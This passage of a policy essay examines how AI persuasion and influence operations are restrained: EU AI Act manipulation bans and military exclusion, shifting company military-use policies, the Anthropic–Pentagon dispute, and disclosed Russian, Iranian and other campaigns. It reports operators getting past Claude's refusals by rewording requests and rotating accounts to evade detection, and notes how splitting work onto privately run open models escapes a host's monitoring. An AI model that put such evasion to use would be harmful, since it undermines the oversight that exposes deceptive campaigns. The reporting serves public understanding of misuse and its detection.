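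This approach suits abilities that carry over easily from one use to another, because a developer has to test for manipulation even if it hoped only to help mediators. But Meta declined to sign the code, and the threshold leaves out small models. A common estimate of training effort is six calculations for each parameter and each piece of text. Llama 3.1-8B has 8 billion parameters and learned from about 15 trillion pieces of text, so its training took roughly

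6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) ≈ 7 × 10²³ calculations,

less than a tenth of the threshold. Yet Hackenburg and colleagues made this model at least as persuasive as the 2024 version of GPT-4o.

### The ban on harmful manipulation

Since February 2025 the Act has also banned some manipulation outright. A system breaks the ban if all of the following are true:

- It uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
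- These techniques appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision.
- People therefore make a decision they would not otherwise have made.
- The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

A second ban covers systems that harmfully exploit people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that both bans aim to protect people's ability to decide for themselves. A company that violates either ban can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

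Under recital 29, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, the bans can apply even if neither the provider nor the user intended any harm. A charity could therefore break the law with a chatbot that it built to help people. The European Commission's guidelines place "lawful persuasion" outside the scope of the bans, so an honest mediator is unlikely to break them.

If the two villages were in the EU and a marketing firm used AI to pose as a neighbour, the firm would probably have broken the ban if a deceived villager then wrecked the other village's sluices. If the messages only made the villages dislike each other, a regulator would struggle to identify a decision the messages had caused, or to show that the harm was significant. The ban therefore fits a chatbot that defrauds its user better than propaganda that slowly changes opinions.

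### Does a therapy label change a product's duties?

Marketing a product as therapy can change its legal category, which usually adds to its maker's duties. Suppose two companies sell identical chatbots, one claiming to treat depression and the other to "support wellbeing". The first chatbot is probably a medical device, so its maker needs evidence that it is safe and works, and may later have high-risk duties too. The second company avoids most of these duties, even if its customers are just as depressed. Companies therefore have a reason to avoid claiming that their products treat a condition, while still attracting people who need treatment.

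The Act makes some allowance for therapy. According to the European Commission's *Recital 29*, the bans on manipulation should not affect lawful psychological treatment that follows medical standards, such as those on explicit consent. A therapist may have to influence a patient in ways that would be improper in a shop. But the recital makes a similar allowance for ordinary advertising that complies with the law, so the exception is not limited to therapy.

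ICT&health's *First EU AI Act guidelines* describes the allowance more loosely, saying that AI may influence users to change their behaviour if health is the primary goal. This condition is easier to meet than the recital's own, and almost any wellness company could claim to meet it, so this reading would make the label more valuable.

The Commission's guidelines, as quoted by the reference site artificialintelligenceact.eu, also give an example of a therapeutic chatbot that the law forbids. The chatbot is meant to support people with mental disabilities, but it exploits their limited intellectual capacities to sell them expensive medical products. Labelling it as therapy does not exempt its maker from the ban, and it does not stop others from using the same underlying model for propaganda, because the duties that come with a therapy label mainly protect the patient.

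### The military exclusion

The Act does not apply to AI used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". This exclusion remains in the version that the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) marked up with the 2026 amendments. The exclusion covers systems "with or without modification", whatever the type of organisation, so a private contractor can rely on it too.

A company that sells a mediation assistant to civilians has to follow the EU AI Act. But if an army uses that assistant only for psychological operations, the Act does not cover that use. Other laws, including the laws of war, still apply. The EU excluded military use because its powers over national security are limited, not because it found military AI to be safe.

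### Companies that changed their minds

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policies explicitly banned "military and warfare" uses. The Intercept reported that month that the company had deleted the phrase but kept a ban on using its services to harm people or develop weapons. OpenAI said that some national security work fitted its mission, such as a project with DARPA to secure open-source software. In June 2025, the US defence department awarded the company a contract worth up to $200 million for prototypes for both "warfighting" and administration.

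The old wording, a general ban on military use, was much easier to apply because it excluded an army's psychological operations unit based on who the user was. Under the new wording, someone has to decide whether a campaign of tailored messages harms people. OpenAI does act against covert influence operations, but it has to recognise them first, which the old ban did not require.

Google dropped a similar promise a year later. In 2018, after thousands of employees protested against its analysis of drone footage for the Pentagon, the company published a list of AI applications it would not pursue. These included weapons, and surveillance that violated international norms. Google removed the list in February 2025. Two senior executives, Demis Hassabis and James Manyika, argued in a joint statement that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments with shared values should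 work together to support national security. Google still promised human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law.

A company can have respectable reasons to help defend a democracy. But each company could change its rules alone, without the agreement of anyone the rules protected, so a peacebuilder who chose a supplier because it banned military work had no guarantee that the ban would last.

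### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic refused to relax two of its restrictions for the US defence department, a customer that the Trump administration had renamed the Department of War. Anthropic would not allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a human in the decision. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that the department would contract only with AI companies that accepted "any lawful use". According to PPC Land, Amodei told CBS News that the company already supported about 98 to 99% of potential uses.

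The Pentagon replied that it did not want to do either of these things. ARY News' *Anthropic cannot accede to Pentagon's request in AI safeguards dispute, CEO says* reports that the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, asked to use the model "for all lawful purposes" and set a deadline of 5:01 pm on Friday 27 February. If Anthropic refused, the department would end the partnership and declare the company a "supply chain risk", a label that Amodei said the government had previously reserved for adversaries.

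Even if the department had no interest in the two uses, it might have had reason to resist a written ban, because the two sides may have meant different things by "autonomous" and "surveillance", as Fortune (2026) pointed out. They also disagreed about who should set the limits. A government can reasonably object when a supplier restricts lawful operations, though the supplier may also have good reason to doubt that the law will keep up with what its product can do. An Anthropic spokesperson told Fortune that a late compromise included "legalese" that would let the department disregard the safeguards at will. This resembles the trouble over "peaceful purposes" in India's reactor agreement, except that this time the supplier objected to the wording before accepting it.

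Anthropic did not give way, and in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei announced that a letter confirming the designation had arrived on 4 March and that the company would challenge the designation in court. He wrote that it applied only to customers' use of Claude, Anthropic's model, as a direct part of contracts with the department, and so did not affect most customers. Late on the day of the deadline, OpenAI had announced an agreement to supply the department's classified network. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said this agreement also included limits on domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weapons.

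A supplier normally enforces a restriction by threatening to withdraw the product, but here the customer threatened the supplier and could buy from a competitor. Anthropic could control only what its own model did for the department, not the department's use of other models. The dispute also provides little evidence about restrictions on military persuasion, because neither of the two uses Anthropic refused involved influence operations.

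### Llama and the Chinese military

Anthropic could refuse because its customer still needed something from it. Meta had no such leverage over people who had already downloaded Llama, its family of open-weight models. Llama's licence terms banned military, warfare and espionage uses, but in November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers had built a military tool on an early Llama model with 13 billion parameters. Some of the researchers worked at institutes under the Academy of Military Science, the main research body of China's armed forces.

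A June 2024 paper describes ChatBIT, a model fine-tuned on about 100,000 records of military dialogue to answer questions and help process intelligence. Its developers hoped to use it later for training simulations and command decisions. Reuters could not confirm how well it worked, and the paper does not show that any unit used it.

Meta told Reuters that any use of its models by the Chinese military was unauthorised and broke its policy. It also called the role of a single outdated model irrelevant, given how much China was investing in AI. The model may indeed have added little harm, since the researchers could have chosen another. But Meta was also in effect admitting that its policy had made little difference. It could not recall the copies, and suing a Chinese military institute would have achieved very little.

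A few days after the report, Meta made an exception to its ban on military use and opened Llama to American agencies and contractors working on defence and national security, including Lockheed Martin. Until then, the ban had mainly restrained organisations that respect licences, such as American defence contractors, while the Chinese researchers had ignored it.

### The campaigns OpenAI found in 2026

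Companies that host their models can catch at least some of the people who break their rules. On 8 October 2026 OpenAI published *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, a report on two influence campaigns whose users it had banned. One came from Russia and targeted Latin America, and the other came from Iran and dealt mainly with the war between Iran and the United States.

The Russian operators ran an organisation called the Social Research Center under a false identity, "Mia Clark". *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the organisation presented itself as a research platform on the Indian diaspora in Latin America. It recruited local people, who apparently did honest research without knowing that they worked for Russians. These employees, not the AI, wrote much of what the organisation published.

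The operators used ChatGPT mostly for office work. NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that they used it to write many of their progress updates to superiors. They also used it to make fake leaked documents and scripts for fake recordings. Johnson's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (2026) describes a recording in which a supposed employee of Bolivia's state water company claimed that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The Bolivian government denied the claim.

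One hoax spread from Peru to Poland. The operators said they had impersonated a regional education authority and persuaded some Peruvian schools to hold events about Ukraine that featured Stepan Bandera. Many Ukrainian nationalists admire Bandera, but many Poles revile him because his movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian outlet reported on one event, a Polish outlet repeated the story, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning people who professed support for Bandera from entering the country. The operators exploited an old grievance they understood, much as the operator in the river dispute would.

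The Iranian operators invented seven journalists. They used ChatGPT to polish long articles, write pitches to editors and produce batches of comments in English and Persian. OpenAI found almost 100 articles under the false names in about a dozen outlets, one of which had nearly two million Facebook followers, according to Antoniuk. The comments drew few likes or replies. Darren Linvill, who studies influence operations at Clemson University, told NPR that AI had helped the Iranians write authentically enough for legitimate outlets, which would have been much harder for them a few years earlier.

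OpenAI rates the impact of such campaigns from 1 to 6. Few had scored above 2, but it gave the Russian campaign a 5 and the Iranian one a 4. These ratings measure how far material spread, not how many people changed their minds. A government may deny a rumour that few people believed, and the Russians also took credit for events they had not caused. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) likewise accepts that AI can improve the quantity and quality of foreign campaigns, but considers their effect on public opinion an open question.

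### Good purposes as a disguise

Both campaigns reached audiences by pretending to do useful work, such as research or journalism. About six weeks earlier, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) had described Russian accounts that promoted a self-described "expert community" based in Israel.

An operator can also claim a good purpose to make software look respectable. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Turkish company's platform presented as a tool for countering disinformation. The platform's operators used Claude to build a system for profiling voters in all 222 Malaysian constituencies by race, religion and attitudes to royalty. They ran about 1,000 fake accounts and invented dossiers about an opposition politician. Anthropic found no evidence that the material had spread into real communities.

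Claude refused some requests and identified one dossier as material for political defamation. The operators then negotiated milder wording and continued to build the platform. A supplier that approved customers by their stated purpose might well have accepted this one, since many honest organisations counter disinformation. Anthropic had better evidence because it could see what the customer was building.

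### Why hosting makes detection possible

Because OpenAI runs ChatGPT on its own computers, it could read the operators' requests and close their accounts. It found Russian reports on wages and on hiring and firing decisions, which helped its investigators conclude that the Russians controlled the research centre. NPR quotes Linvill as saying that the operators' shortcut "helped get them caught".

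Disguising their location did not always protect users from being identified. OpenAI does not offer its models in Russia, so the Russian operators connected through virtual private networks. Iranian propagandists whom Anthropic banned also used them and registered with foreign phone numbers. But they repeatedly named their institutions and jobs in conversations with Claude, and Anthropic traced the accounts to three state-aligned organisations.

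If these operators had run Llama on their own computers, Meta would have received none of this information. Outsiders could still have studied what the operators published. Anthropic, for instance, noticed one network partly because its websites posted almost identical articles about Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. But published articles rarely reveal a payroll, and a careful operator can vary the wording and the timing.

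Hosting companies also see only part of many campaigns. OpenAI warned in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (February 2026) that operators may use different models at different stages of their work. Its October 2025 report of the same name describes Russian operators who asked ChatGPT to write prompts for other companies' video generators. An operator could run an open model privately for work that would expose the campaign and use a hosted model only to correct the grammar.

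The published cases are also a biased sample because companies can report only the operations they found. Careless operators are probably overrepresented, so the reports show that hosting can expose a campaign, but they can't be used to estimate the share of campaigns it exposes.

### Which restrictions held, and for how long

| Restriction | Whom it restrained | How long it held |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ban on military use | Military customers | Until January 2024 |
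| Google's pledge on weapons and surveillance | Google itself | June 2018 to February 2025 |
| Anthropic's two refused uses | The US defence department, when using Claude | Anthropic kept them in 2026 despite the department's threats |
| Llama's ban on military use | Organisations that respect licences | Until November 2024 for American defence users; ineffective against the Chinese researchers |
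| Bans on operators' accounts | Operators who could not easily return | Less than a year in one Russian case |
| EU ban on harmful manipulation | Companies that operate openly in the EU | In force since February 2025 |

The Russian case in the table is an operation that OpenAI reported in October 2024. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) reports that it returned within a year and was also using other companies' tools. In Bangladesh, one person rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce political fake news and evade limits and detection. Anthropic counted at least 300 invented stories, or about ten per account. If an operator can set up a new account in an hour, losing one after ten stories is inconvenient but won't deter them.

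Bans can also come late. The articles that OpenAI traced to the Iranian journalists appeared over about 15 months, from July 2025 to October 2026. Closing the accounts stopped the operators from using them but did not withdraw the articles. Exposure led the Middle East Monitor, which had published at least 21 of the articles, to take down the false authors' pages.

Detection worked best when a company could name the operation publicly, because editors and platforms could then act as well. The EU's rules suit companies that sell openly in Europe, such as a therapy company that manipulates its customers, because they can't avoid a fine by registering a new email address. A foreign operator who hides behind a research centre has little reason to fear these rules, and an army that works only for national security is exempt.
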